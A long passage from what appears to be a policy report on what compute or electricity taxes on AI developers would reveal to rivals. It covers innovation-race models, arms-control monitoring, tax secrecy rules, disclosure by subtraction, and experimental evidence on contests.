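Here c is the yearly cost of full effort, λ and μ are the yearly rates at which a competitor completes the first and second stages, and r is the discount rate. Suppose full effort costs $1 billion a year, the stages take six months and two years on average, and r is 10 percent. The leader continues if the prize is above $2 billion, but the laggard continues only if it is above $3.1 billion. If the prize is between those amounts, learning that it is behind is enough to make the laggard drop out.

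Both thresholds rise in proportion to cost. At $40 billion a year, roughly what Anthropic was spending on compute in late 2026, the laggard would stay in the race for any prize worth more than $124 billion. If the prize is dominance of the AI market, its value would be well above that, so filings would be more likely to discourage small developers than leading ones.

### News that success is possible

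A rival's progress can also encourage a laggard, because it proves that the goal is within reach. Bimpikis and colleagues include this effect by assuming that the first stage may be impossible. Suppose both competitors initially think the stage has a 50 percent chance of being possible, and each would need a year on average to finish it if it is. If a year passes and both can see that neither has succeeded, their confidence falls to 12 percent. If each sees only its own failure, their confidence falls to about 27 percent, provided the second stage is too long for anyone to have finished it.

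Secrecy also discourages competitors. After that same year, a competitor that has made no progress would think it 63 percent likely that its rival has already finished the first stage, if that stage is possible at all. It may quit because it assumes it has fallen behind.

A contest organizer wants the innovation to arrive, preferably soon. Bimpikis and colleagues find that, with the same expected budget and a final prize large enough to keep laggards in, hiding progress makes success more likely, while announcing it at once makes any success come sooner. They recommend a compromise in which the organizer stays silent for a period and then reveals any progress so far. Both competitors then continue to the end if either has finished the first stage, and quit if neither has. This compromise beats immediate disclosure, and it also beats full secrecy when the first stage looks doubtful and the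 second is very long.

A government that fears haste would want the opposite of what the organizer wants. It might prefer prompt publication when nobody is making progress, and silence when news of a breakthrough would bring others back into the race. Annual filing works somewhat like a repeated silent period, but the government would choose the date for administrative reasons, and the filing would show compute instead of completed stages. Rivals could still take a sudden rise in compute as a sign that a new method works.

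Rivals could also read a developer's compute tax filing as a sign of how much the developer values winning. *Fighting for Lemons* models a multi-stage contest in which losing a stage is partly good news, because it suggests the rival thinks highly of the prize. In that model, contestants have stronger incentives overall when information is private than when it is public.

A laggard may also stay in the race but change its methods. In Kim and Poggi's *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (2025), firms choose between building a product with an old technology and first looking for a better one. Suppose that, on average, building with the old technology takes four years, while the new one takes two years to discover and another year to build with. Both firms start by looking for the new technology. Once one finds it, the other has a 20 percent chance of winning if it switches to the old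 technology but only 17 percent if it keeps searching, so it switches if it sees the discovery. By analogy, a developer that saw a rival's compute jump might drop slow work, including safety research, and take the quickest route available.

### Laggards that gamble

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard can be more dangerous than an equal, whereas in one-shot models the main danger is a close rival. In their model, two states learn about a risky technology, passing through three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can deploy a version of the technology or wait until it knows more. Deployment is safe at the third level.

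In one example, a state that deploys the most capable version it can build has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. If it deploys a version one level below that, the risk is 1 percent. A laggard at the first level can deploy only one version, so it must take the 11 percent risk or wait. If it catches up to the second level, it can deploy a version as capable as the first-level one at a risk of 1 percent.

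The laggard waits if enmity is moderate or its basic version rarely succeeds, and the race then becomes riskier when the laggard catches up. If enmity is high and the basic version often succeeds, the laggard deploys it at once, and the leader may hurry to win before the laggard causes a disaster. In that case, the race becomes safer when the laggard catches up. With three states, a race between two leaders and one laggard is sometimes safer than either a tie or a race with a single leader.

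Both states in this model always know each other's level, so the model does not compare secrecy with publicity. But it suggests that a developer that believed it was level with its rival might wait, then gamble if a filing showed that it was behind. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants also took more risks when they were behind.

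Stafford and colleagues worry that ending secrecy about the technology itself would turn weak laggards, which have no chance even if they gamble, into capable ones. Tax filings would be less dangerous in this respect, because they would show a laggard how much compute its rival has but not how to build the technology.

### Why a pact needs the right gap

Rivals that meet repeatedly can also agree not to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, studies a deal like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to develop them and received help with civilian nuclear energy. In the model, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays constant. If either side cheats, both race from then on.

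A laggard that is close behind would rather try to overtake than accept the deal. A leader that is far ahead would rather keep its discoveries, because it has little to fear from a race. In one example, both accept when the leader is two discoveries ahead, but the laggard refuses at a gap of one and the leader refuses at a gap of three or more.

This pattern appears when the stakes are high and ordinary advances in AI are moderately valuable. If ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard far enough behind stays out of the race anyway. If they are worth too much, no deal is possible at any gap. Raising the stakes of the final prize can make a deal easier, because the leader then has more to lose from a race. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing to a quarter of its value in the example, the leader refused a deal at every gap.

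Cash payments can fail in cases where sharing technology works. A laggard that takes money and stops its research falls further behind, until it is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this refuses the money and races while it still can.

Publishing compute figures could lead to such a deal or prevent one. Suppose the leader is two discoveries ahead but believes it is four ahead. Accurate figures might persuade it to negotiate. But if it correctly believes it is two ahead, a large difference in compute could mislead it into overestimating its lead and refusing a deal.

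Stafford and Trager also dispute how far the one-shot results of Armstrong and colleagues apply. Like Emery-Xu and colleagues, they object that nobody yet knows exactly what it takes to win. They add that one-shot models leave no room to punish a cheater later, which is where information about rivals can help.

### Filings as a check on a pact

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, models this kind of punishment. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) receives A, the other receives B, and both lose c if either has accelerated. If only one country accelerates, the other builds AGI first with probability x, which is below one half.

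If the countries choose only once, each accelerates whatever the other does when:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the left side is 1.6. If c is 1, both accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is 2, mutual restraint is also stable, but only if each trusts the other to hold back.

In the repeated version, AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries earn smaller returns until it does. Restraint can then last even when c is 1, because a country that accelerates can expect its rival to do the same from then on. Abraham and colleagues stress that this threat works only if countries can detect cheating. Their model assumes that countries detect it immediately.

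Extending the model to slower detection shows how a delay in filing could make cheating worthwhile. Suppose each round is a quarter, with a 10 percent chance that AGI arrives. In quarters when it does not, each country earns 0.3 if both hold back and 0.2 if both accelerate, while one that accelerates alone earns 0.4. Keeping the pact is worth 8.7 in total. Cheating is worth 7.1 if the rival responds after one quarter, 8.0 after a year and 9.2 after three years. It becomes the better choice when the response takes eight quarters. Under the Warner bill, a developer that began cheating in January 2027 would not have to report that month's electricity use until December 31, 2028, eight quarters later. The payoffs are invented, but they show how a quarterly filing might sustain a pact that an annual one could not.

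Other recent models treat information differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players who learn about safety at the same fixed rate. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's internal capabilities become visible only after a deployment lag, when they also begin to generate profits and risk. A compute filing made promptly might warn rivals earlier than a product release would.

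What a filing could verify depends on what the pact limits. A cap on total compute would be the easiest to check, since cheating on a large scale means buying or renting many more chips. Stafford and Trager expect the hiring and purchases needed for large-scale cheating to be visible even without formal inspection. They also find that some deals survive even if the leader cannot see the laggard's research at all.

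A cap on training would be much harder to check. Final training runs account for a small part of a developer's compute, so a developer could double the compute it uses for them by taking chips away from customers or experiments, without changing its reported total. A developer that kept its promise could also look guilty, because growth in its customer business would raise that total. If rivals mistook the growth for cheating and started to race, the filing would have caused the pact to collapse.

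### Transparency and security

States rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though arms races are expensive for everyone. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes this to a tradeoff in monitoring, which must reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, no deal is possible.

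The first condition becomes stricter as cheating becomes more rewarding. Suppose an attempt to cheat costs 1 and succeeds 5 percent of the time, and success is worth 100 more than punishment. An attempt then gains 4 on average. If the deal creates a surplus of 10 that can reward compliance, a cheater must face at least a 40 percent chance of losing it. Success itself exposes the cheater, so monitoring has to catch about 37 percent of the other attempts. If success were worth only 50, catching 11 percent would be enough. (These numbers are invented and ignore discounting.)

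Some states have resisted arms inspections because they worried about what else the inspectors would see. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspections would expose its military weaknesses. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors even after it had suspended its banned programs, because it believed that the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

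Data centers, like warships, are visible to satellites, which makes it possible to estimate their capacity. It is much harder to see what the machines inside are doing. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone". AI's civilian and military uses are so closely intertwined, and often so alike, that checking compliance with a limit would require intrusive access to military and economic secrets.

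Compute filings would be less intrusive than inspections, but Coe and Vaynman warn that even voluntary reports can let the other side infer more than the reporting state meant to disclose. A company-wide total would reveal fairly little beyond scale. Site-by-site figures would be easier to check against satellite images, but would also expose expansion plans and show a hostile state which sites matter most. Developers might therefore agree to report the total but resist giving the site-by-site figures that make it verifiable.

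In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty about rivals' capabilities invites miscalculation, so a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the problem, because competitors are already cutting corners. Filings could reduce the uncertainty that worries Kreps without slowing developers down, which would leave Brundage's objection unanswered.

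### Would developers report honestly?

A developer might want to exaggerate its compute to discourage rivals that are behind, or understate it to avoid alarming them. A tax changes both incentives. The argument that follows is an inference from general reasoning about signals, not a result from the race models.

Under a tax, a developer that overstates its compute owes more money, so a high figure in a tax filing is more believable than a boast to investors. But at current rates the cost is small. An operator that wanted to appear to use 200 megawatts all year instead of 100 would owe Virginia an extra $9.6 million. Under a 3 percent tax on receipts, inventing $1 billion of sales would cost $30 million. A developer that spends billions of dollars a quarter could afford either if it expected a rival to give up as a result. Meters, audits and penalties would do more than the tax to prevent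 overstatement. An operator on grid power cannot raise its meter reading without drawing the electricity.

A low figure is harder to interpret. The developer may be small, may have legally lowered its tax by moving work abroad, or may have lied. If a rival thinks that one in four returns understates use by a fifth, it should read a reported 100 megawatts as about 106 on average, but it still would not know whether this developer used 100 or 125.

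Raising the tax rate would make exaggeration more expensive and avoidance more rewarding, so high figures would become more credible and low figures less credible. A rule that only requires disclosure has neither effect. Under the Warner bill, for example, an operator could report a large power contract that it barely used and owe no tax on the unused power.

Kim and Poggi's results bear on part of this argument. In their model, firms conceal a breakthrough when the prize is very large and the law protects those who used an invention before someone else patented it. When the prize is moderate, they patent the breakthrough and license it. *Preemption Games with Private Information* similarly finds that stronger patent rights do not necessarily lead firms to disclose more. But firms in Kim and Poggi's model only decide whether to reveal a real discovery and cannot file a false return.

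A slowdown pact would make underreporting more tempting, because a developer that exceeded its limit would want to report a low figure to hide the breach as well as to reduce its tax. Rivals checking the pact should therefore trust figures from the electric utility or the chip supplier more than the developer's own. Virginia already gets most of its figures from utilities, which have no stake in the race.

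## The record of existing taxes: what becomes public

Most tax returns stay secret, so rivals can't learn from them directly, even if meters and audits make them accurate. But governments publish what each tax raises, companies publish accounts, and some regulators publish figures for every firm they license. When only a few companies pay a tax, these sources can reveal a good deal about each of them.

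### Tax secrecy in the United States

The main federal rule, section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code (*Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information*), makes tax returns and "return information" confidential unless the code authorizes disclosure. Return information includes a taxpayer's identity, receipts, payments and tax liability, and whether the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is auditing the taxpayer.

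The section applies to any return the code requires, so it would cover returns for a new excise tax (a tax on a particular good or activity) if Congress put the tax in the code, as it normally does. It would not cover returns for Virginia's electricity tax, which fall under state secrecy law, or the site reports in the Warner bill, which are not tax returns.

Treasury and IRS staff may see a return if their work requires it, and so may Justice Department lawyers in tax cases. State tax agencies can request returns, and the Census Bureau receives some return information for its statistics. The tax committees of Congress can obtain any return and may make it public. In December 2022 the House Ways and Means Committee released six years of Donald Trump's returns.

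A shareholder of record that owns at least 1 percent of a corporation's stock may also inspect its returns on written request. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. All three build competing models. If their holdings qualify, they could ask to see the compute tax returns of the companies they invested in. The code makes it a crime for such a shareholder to pass the returns on, but that doesn't stop a rival that is itself a shareholder from seeing them. These investors already know how much compute they rent to the companies, so they would mainly learn how much the companies get elsewhere.

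When an excise tax requires registration, the Treasury may publish the names of registered taxpayers. If a compute tax required registration, rivals could therefore learn who pays it, though not how much. Congress could also make the amounts public, as it did for each income taxpayer's payment in 1924. Newspapers printed the lists, but Congress repealed the rule two years later.

### The leak to ProPublica

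The Internal Revenue Code's *Unauthorized disclosure of information* makes it a crime for current and former federal employees and contractors to disclose returns without permission. Taxpayers can also sue for damages.

These penalties did not deter Charles Littlejohn, a contractor who worked on IRS systems, from giving Trump's tax records to The New York Times. In 2020 he copied the records of thousands of the wealthiest Americans, covering more than 15 years, and passed them to the news organization ProPublica, which began publishing articles about them in June 2021. According to prosecutors, he used broad database searches to hide what he was looking for and evaded the controls on large downloads. He pleaded guilty to one count of unauthorized disclosure, and in January 2024 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison, the maximum. The IRS later counted more than 400,000 affected taxpayers,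 most of them businesses.

Almost a year passed between the theft and the first article, and many of the records were already several years old. Rivals would learn little about a fast-growing developer's current size from a leak that slow. But someone who sold figures directly to a rival could deliver them within days, and no newspaper article would alert investigators. The records of a compute tax with a handful of payers would also be easier to steal, because a thief could copy the few numbers that matter by hand, without a large download.

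### How subtraction works

A developer may be able to work out a rival's electricity use without seeing its tax return. Suppose two developers, A and B, are the only payers of a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour, and the government announces that the tax raised $100 million last year. A paid $60 million, so it knows that B paid $40 million. Dividing by the rate shows that B used 4 billion kilowatt-hours, an average of about 457 megawatts. B can do the same calculation for A, but outsiders learn only the combined figure.

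When three companies pay the tax, each can subtract its own payment from the published total to find what the other two paid together. If A paid $50 million, B $30 million and C $20 million, A learns that B and C paid a combined $50 million. If A also knows that B uses more power than C but no more than twice as much, B must have paid between $25 million and $33 million. If C reports its own payment to investors, A can calculate B's exactly.

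Any error in the total ends up in the remainder. In the two-payer case, if $5 million of the $100 million were late payments for the year before, A would overestimate B's use by $5 million out of $35 million, or 14 percent. Virginia's first receipts fell so far short of the tax due that an operator subtracting its own tax from them might have concluded that its competitors had almost shut down.

Statistical agencies face the same problem when they publish tables about industries with few firms, so they have rules for which figures to withhold. Under the simplest rule, they publish a total only if it covers a minimum number of firms, often three. If a total covers only two firms, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's, whereas with three, two of them would have to pool their figures to find the third's.

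A minimum is not enough if two firms dominate. Suppose A paid $50 million, B $45 million and C $5 million. B can subtract its own payment from the $100 million total and get $55 million, only 10 percent more than A paid. Many agencies therefore use the p-percent rule, under which they subtract the two largest contributions and withhold the total if the remainder is less than p percent of the largest. With p at 15, an agency would withhold this total, because the remaining $5 million is only 10 percent of $50 million. It could publish the total in the earlier example, where the remainder was 40 percent.

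Hiding a single figure in a table often fails, because readers can work it out from the total. If a national tax raised $500 million and the figures for all states but one add up to $460 million, taxpayers in the missing state paid $40 million. The agency has to hide at least one other state's figure too, which is called complementary suppression. This works for surveys but is harder to apply to tax revenue, because legislators want to know how much a tax they passed has raised.

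### Australia's mining tax

Australia faced this conflict in 2013. Its Minerals Resource Rent Tax, on iron ore and coal, had begun the previous July and had few payers. The government's monthly accounts showed A$501 million from all resource rent taxes in the first quarter, without a separate figure for the mining tax. The opposition accused the government of hiding a failure. In *Mining Tax Revenue Subject to Taxpayer Confidentiality*, the finance minister, Wong (2013), replied that the tax office could not release the figure without breaching secrecy law.

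Three weeks later the tax commissioner decided he could release a combined total for two quarters. Jordan (2013), in *Mineral Resource Rent Tax Instalments*, told the Treasurer that it was A$126 million. He had considered the number of payers, how uncertain any inference about one of them would be, and how much larger the second quarter's payments were than the first's. The Treasurer published the figure the same day, according to the Australian Treasury (2013). In testimony recorded in the Senate Standing Committee on Economics' *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2013), the commissioner said that the first quarter's total was still protected, but that the combined total carried only a "low to medium" risk of improper disclosure.

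Parliament then removed the restriction. The Australian Government's *Tax Laws Amendment (2013 Measures No. 2) Bill 2013* (2013), which became law, allows the government to publish what each tax raises even if readers can work out what a particular company paid. Its explanatory notes give the example of two beer companies that are the only payers of an excise. Each company can work out what the other paid from the total, but the government may still publish it. The government may also publish the total if one company leaves the industry and the figure becomes the other's tax bill. It must merge the figure into a broader category only if the payer is an individual. The same law requires the tax commissioner to publish limited tax information about large companies by name.

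Outsiders could sometimes narrow down who was paying a tax without official help. *Australia's mining tax expected revenue continues to disappoint* describes a newspaper analysis of one half-year in which only BHP, of the three big iron ore miners, had to pay. A competitor that knew this could treat the tax's receipts for those months as an upper limit on BHP's payment.

US law is closer to Australia's old rule. Section 6103 allows publication of data that cannot identify a taxpayer "directly or indirectly". If only two companies paid a tax, each could subtract its own payment from the total to find the other's, so the IRS might have to withhold the total or combine it with revenue from other taxes. Congress could change the law, as Australia did, and legislators who had promised large revenues from a compute tax would face similar demands to show how much it had raised.

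### The UK Digital Services Tax

The UK's Digital Services Tax has more payers, but a few of them also pay most of it. It takes 2 percent of the revenue that large search engines, social media platforms and online marketplaces earn from UK users. A group of companies pays only if these services earn more than £500 million worldwide and more than £25 million from UK users, and its first £25 million of UK revenue is exempt. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Digital Services Tax* (2022), 18 groups paid £358 million for 2020–21, and five of them paid £324 million of that.

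Dividing the total by 2 percent gives £17.9 billion of taxed revenue. If one of the five had paid £100 million, it could work out that the other four paid £224 million, on £11.2 billion of taxed revenue, but not how much each of them paid. When there are five large payers of similar size, the total hides each one's payment from the others fairly well.

The National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament on public spending, did not name the groups that paid the Digital Services Tax, citing taxpayer confidentiality. But it published charts with a bar for each group. One chart compares each group's Digital Services Tax with its corporation tax, the UK's tax on company profits. Three groups paid no corporation tax, and three others paid between 13 and 19 times as much corporation tax as Digital Services Tax.

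A competitor could try to match these bars to company accounts. Suppose a group's accounts show £95 million in corporation tax, and a competitor concludes that the group's bar is the one where the digital tax was 5 percent of the two taxes combined. The group must have paid £5 million in Digital Services Tax, on £250 million of taxed revenue. The match would take some guesswork, since the tax in a company's accounts often differs from what it paid that year. But with only 18 groups, removing the names gives limited protection.

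British companies' annual accounts are public and might also show the tax itself, but companies don't necessarily list it separately. It is a tax on revenue, and the UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025) notes that most companies can deduct it from taxable profits as an expense, so they can include it in operating costs. If a foreign subsidiary makes the sales, the tax may not appear in the British accounts at all.

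The same would probably happen with an electricity tax on AI developers. A developer that drew 1.4 gigawatts all year would owe about $123 million at one cent per kilowatt-hour. If it spent $40 billion a year on compute, Anthropic's pace in late 2026, the tax would be about 0.3 percent of that spending, too little for investors to expect a separate line in its accounts. US accounting rules require listed companies to break down the income taxes they pay by jurisdiction, but this requirement does not cover taxes on electricity or receipts.

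The British returns surprised even the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC). It had expected 20 groups to pay, but 11 of them paid nothing. One paid almost five times the forecast, and six payers were not in the original forecast. The pandemic explains part of this, because it hurt travel companies and helped online marketplaces. But competitors relying on public information would hardly have done better. If they don't know who pays a tax, they cannot tell whose figure is left after subtraction.

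Receipts have since more than doubled, to £808 million in 2024–25. For the first year of payments, the UK government's review gives a total of £380 million, but the National Audit Office gives £358 million. If there were only two payers, one that had paid £200 million would calculate the other's payment as £180 million from the first figure or £158 million from the second.

### New York sports betting

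New York publishes separate figures for each company that takes sports bets online. The state taxes their revenue, the money they keep after paying out winnings, at 51 percent. Its gaming commission also reports the "handle", the total that customers bet, and the "hold", the share of the handle that the company keeps.

Competitors see these figures within days. InGame (2026), a gambling news site, reports that the commission published results for the week ending Sunday, January 18, 2026, on the following Thursday. FanDuel, the largest of the eight operators by revenue that week, earned $43.1 million with a hold of 21.7 percent. Its customers had therefore bet about $198 million, and it owed the state about $22 million. Monthly figures also come out quickly. *New York Sports Betting Cools Off In May* (Edelstein, 2026) covered the May results on June 8.

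Across all operators, the amount bet that week was 8.2 percent lower than in the same week of 2025, but revenue was 40.6 percent higher because the results of the football games went against the bettors. Someone who saw only the tax payment would have wrongly thought that the market was growing fast.

With both figures, a competitor can separate a company's size from its margin. Focus Gaming News' *New York mobile sports betting handle rises in September* (2025) reports that DraftKings took $870.6 million in bets in September 2025 and FanDuel took $790.4 million. FanDuel still earned more, $77.6 million against $66.7 million, because it kept 9.8 percent of the bets and DraftKings kept 7.7 percent. DraftKings could see from this that it needed a better margin more than additional customers.

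The reports also show early on when a smaller competitor is growing. Another InGame (2026) article reports that FanDuel and DraftKings took about 69 percent of bets in April 2026, while third-placed Fanatics grew by more than 40 percent year over year for the second month in a row. *New York Sets Monthly Sports Betting Handle Record in October* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that Fanatics was still gaining share in October, when the market set a monthly record of $2.79 billion in bets.

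New York chose this openness for a licensed industry. The tax does not require it, since the state could collect 51 percent of revenue and keep each company's figures secret. For compute, the nearest equivalent is the Warner bill, though its figures would come out far more slowly. New York's example shows that a regulator can collect and publish such data in less than a week if the law requires it and the companies already record it.

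### What rivals could learn from a compute tax

A national electricity tax like the Salinas proposal would have too many payers for a rival to work out one developer's use by subtraction. The proposal's projected revenue implies 176 billion taxable kilowatt-hours, while a developer that drew 1.4 gigawatts all year would use about 12 billion. A 5 percent error in the national total would be 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, equal to most of that developer's use.

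A state tax could reveal much more. If Indiana adopted a tax like Virginia's, Amazon's campus for Anthropic might account for a large part of the receipts, and a published state total would set an upper limit on the campus's electricity use. The rival could calculate that limit without paying tax in Indiana or seeing anyone's return. Virginia has too many data centers for its statewide total to reveal much about any one of them, but a breakdown by county or utility might.

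A company could more easily work out a rival's payment by subtraction under the Casar token tax, because a few companies sell most AI services. Suppose the tax raised $2 billion, Google paid $500 million, and Anthropic told investors that it had paid $600 million. If Google thought that companies other than these two and OpenAI had paid 5 to 15 percent of the total, it could estimate OpenAI's payment at $600 million to $800 million. Google could not tell from the payment whether OpenAI owed it on tokens or on revenue, and it could not learn much about OpenAI's training runs from either one.

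Under the Wyden proposal, only a handful of companies are large enough to owe tax on the deemed minimum. If the Treasury reported revenue from that part of the tax separately, perhaps to show that the rule against avoidance was working, each of these companies could subtract its own payment and learn what the others had paid together. Publishing only a single total for all data-center operators would prevent this.

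Court cases could also make figures public under any of these taxes. A company that disputes its bill may have to describe its equipment and electricity use in filings that are normally public, although it can ask the judge to seal trade secrets. Such disputes are most likely in the first years of a new tax, when it is unclear what counts as a data center or a token.

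## Experiments and field studies: what rivals do with the information

The race models predict how a perfectly rational developer would respond to knowing its rivals' position, but real competitors may respond differently. Economists have studied real competitors in laboratory contests and in industries where a government began publishing information that firms had kept private. These studies measured how much rivals spent, whether they gave up or copied each other, what prices they charged, and how hard they tried to hide information.

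None of the studies below measured safety or involved AI developers or compute, though the AI race experiment mentioned earlier did look at risk-taking.

### How much competitors spend

Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton (2013), in *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games*, put 123 students at the University of Nottingham into groups of three that stayed together for 60 rounds. In each round, every player received 1,000 points and could spend any number of them in a contest for a prize of another 1,000. In about half of the groups, the players divided the prize in proportion to their spending. In the other groups, one player won the whole prize, with a chance equal to their share of the group's spending. Players in some groups saw only their own results, while players in others also saw what each rival had spent and earned.

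In theory, this information should make no difference. Rational players who don't mind risk would spend 222 points each, or 667 per group, in both kinds of contest. The table shows what groups spent on average in the last 30 rounds.

| Contest | Players saw only their own results | Players also saw rivals' spending and earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Prize shared | 657 | 794 |
| Winner takes all | 1,110 | 752 |

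Information raised spending by about a fifth when players shared the prize, and cut it by about a third when the winner took everything.

Copying explains much of the increase. Suppose three players share the prize after spending 300, 250 and 200 points. They receive 400, 333 and 267, so the biggest spender makes the largest profit, 100 points. If the other two notice and also spend 300, each player receives 333 and makes only 33. Players who saw only their own results could not tell whom to copy, but they could still work out the group's total spending, much as a taxpayer can subtract its own payment from published revenue. For example, a player who spent 200 points and received a quarter of the prize would know that the group had spent 800.

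When the winner took everything, players who saw only their own wins and losses could not tell how much their rivals were spending. The average player in these groups spent 370 points for a one-in-three chance of winning 1,000, an expected loss of 37. A player who knew that the other two were spending a total of 740 could have maximized their expected profit, at about 20 points, by spending about 120. Players who could see the figures tended to adjust in this direction. Players who could not see them kept overspending, and in the last 30 rounds 70 percent of them earned less than if they had spent nothing.

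This result casts doubt on the race models' assumption that developers choose the best response to what they know. If developers that can't see their rivals overspend as the students did, a secretive race would be more intense than the models predict, and publishing compute figures could calm it. But the experiment had no equivalent of safety, so it doesn't show whether a developer that spent less on winning would spend the savings on precautions or keep the money.

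AI development resembles both contests. Several developers divide the market for AI services, as in the shared contest. A race to build a system far more capable than any other is closer to the winner-take-all contest, and luck plays a part in it. The same filing might therefore encourage developers to spend more on competing for customers but less on racing for a decisive lead.

*Facing Your Opponents* (Mago, Samak and Sheremeta, 2016) found that information about others' effort left total effort in contests unchanged. Fallucchi and colleagues, citing an earlier version of that paper, put spending at 194 percent of the theoretical level without the information and 189 percent with it. They suspect that the results conflict because the experiments differed in length. Mago and colleagues' groups played only 20 rounds, and after 20 rounds the difference between the Nottingham winner-take-all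 groups was not yet statistically significant either.

In an older experiment by Shupp, information also made little difference, and players spent less than theory predicts. They could spend at most 40 points each on a prize of 144, which left them little room to overspend. The large AI developers can raise billions of dollars from investors, so their room to overspend is more like that of the Nottingham students.

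If the calming effect takes more than 20 rounds to appear, annual filings would take more than 20 years to produce it, and quarterly filings more than five. Developers could learn faster than students, because they employ analysts who can work out a good response from a single set of figures. They also start with better information, since they already have estimates of each other's compute.

Both experiments found that information made players' spending more alike. If published compute figures had the same effect on AI developers, the gap between them might narrow. In the race models, rivals who know they are close take fewer precautions than rivals who know they are far apart. Mago and colleagues also found that players spent less when they saw photographs of their opponents. The heads of the leading AI companies already know who their competitors are, so a filing that named them would not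 add that information.

### Leaders, followers and ties

Other experiments have tested how players respond to being ahead or behind. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) had participants play Harris and Vickers's multi-stage patent race, in which the leader in theory invests more than the follower. Leaders actually invested no more than followers who were close behind. The race also did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened, so followers gave up less readily than the theory predicts.

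*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* describes a more recent experiment, in which players had complete information and could benefit from each other's discoveries. Tied players made the most effort, leaders made less, and followers made the least. The two experiments gave different results on whether leaders work harder than followers, perhaps because Zizzo's comparison leaves out followers who were far behind, the players most likely to save their money.

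Players put in more effort when they were tied, which fits the concern that filings would make close rivals such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind hurry. But both experiments relate effort to a player's position, so they cannot show how much of the effect depends on rivals learning that position from a new source.

### Giving up and copying

In *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, Deck and Kimbrough (2017) studied a contest in which the innovation might be impossible. Their 56 participants, mostly students at the University of Alaska Anchorage, competed in pairs by drawing chips from a bag. The bag had an 80 percent chance of containing some green chips; otherwise, every chip was black. Drawing a green chip counted as a success and could win up to $40. Each player could draw up to twice and received $6 for each draw they gave up.

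In some versions of the game, the prize went to the first player to succeed, and in others everyone who succeeded shared it equally. Players learned their rival's first result before the second draw in only some versions. The share of green chips in a good bag also varied.

The table compares players who knew that both had failed with players who knew only about their own failure. The middle columns give the chance, calculated from the rules, that the bag was good. The last two columns show how many percentage points more or less often players drew again when they knew about the rival's failure.

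| Green chips in a good bag | Chance the bag is good after own failure | Chance after both fail | Effect on second draws, winner takes all | Effect on second draws, prize shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 69% | 0 | +1 |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | +7 | −13 |
| 75% | 50% | 20% | −43 | −48 |

News of a rival's failure discouraged players strongly only when success should have been easy. Two failed draws in a row suggest a bad bag if three-quarters of the chips in a good bag are green, but they are unremarkable if only a quarter are. Bimpikis and colleagues' model of two-stage contests has the same logic.

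A rival's success encouraged copying when the prize was shared. With three-quarters of the chips green, players were 59 percentage points more likely to draw again after seeing the rival succeed than after seeing the rival fail. A second success was worth $20 to the player but nothing to the organizer, who needed only one. AI developers that are behind have a similar incentive, because they can still win part of the market by repeating a rival's breakthrough.

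Players who could not see their rival also kept drawing when stopping was worth more. In the winner-take-all contest with three-quarters of the chips green, a second draw after one failure was worth about $2.34 on average, because the bag might be bad or the rival might already have won. Stopping paid $6, but many players drew again. When the Nottingham students in winner-take-all contests could not see each other's spending, they too kept competing after the rational choice was to stop or slow down.

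A compute filing could not produce the strongest effect in this experiment. A developer's largest training run uses about as much electricity whether it fails or succeeds, so the filing would not reveal a failure. Rivals would more likely learn of it from departing staff or a delayed release. But a filing that showed a sudden rise in compute could encourage copying.

### Earlier publication of patent applications

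The US patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted a patent, which took about three and a half years on average. Under the American Inventors Protection Act, passed in 1999, it now publishes most applications after 18 months. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) estimates that the law brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half.

Hegde and colleagues compared 316,563 US patents with European patents on the same inventions, or "twins", to separate the law's effect from the effects of other events, such as the dot-com crash. The European Patent Office had always published after 18 months, so the new law did not change when the twins were published. If later inventors began to cite the US patents more often relative to the twins, the earlier publication was probably the reason.

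In their 2022 working paper, Hegde and colleagues found that the law led to the US patents receiving 14.7 percent more citations over ten years and getting their first citation sooner. Very similar inventions became less alike, while patents in more distant but related areas became more alike. Hegde and colleagues conclude that inventors repeated each other's work less and borrowed more from related areas. Applicants also abandoned fewer applications, as one would expect if they learned sooner that somebody else had a similar invention.

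The law appears to have increased research spending too. Hegde and colleagues compared firms by how much the law sped up patent publication in their fields. Firms in fields where publication sped up by about 16 months more than in others raised their research and development spending by an extra 4 percent. This evidence is weaker than the twin comparison because firms in slow-moving patent fields may have differed in other ways that affected their budgets.

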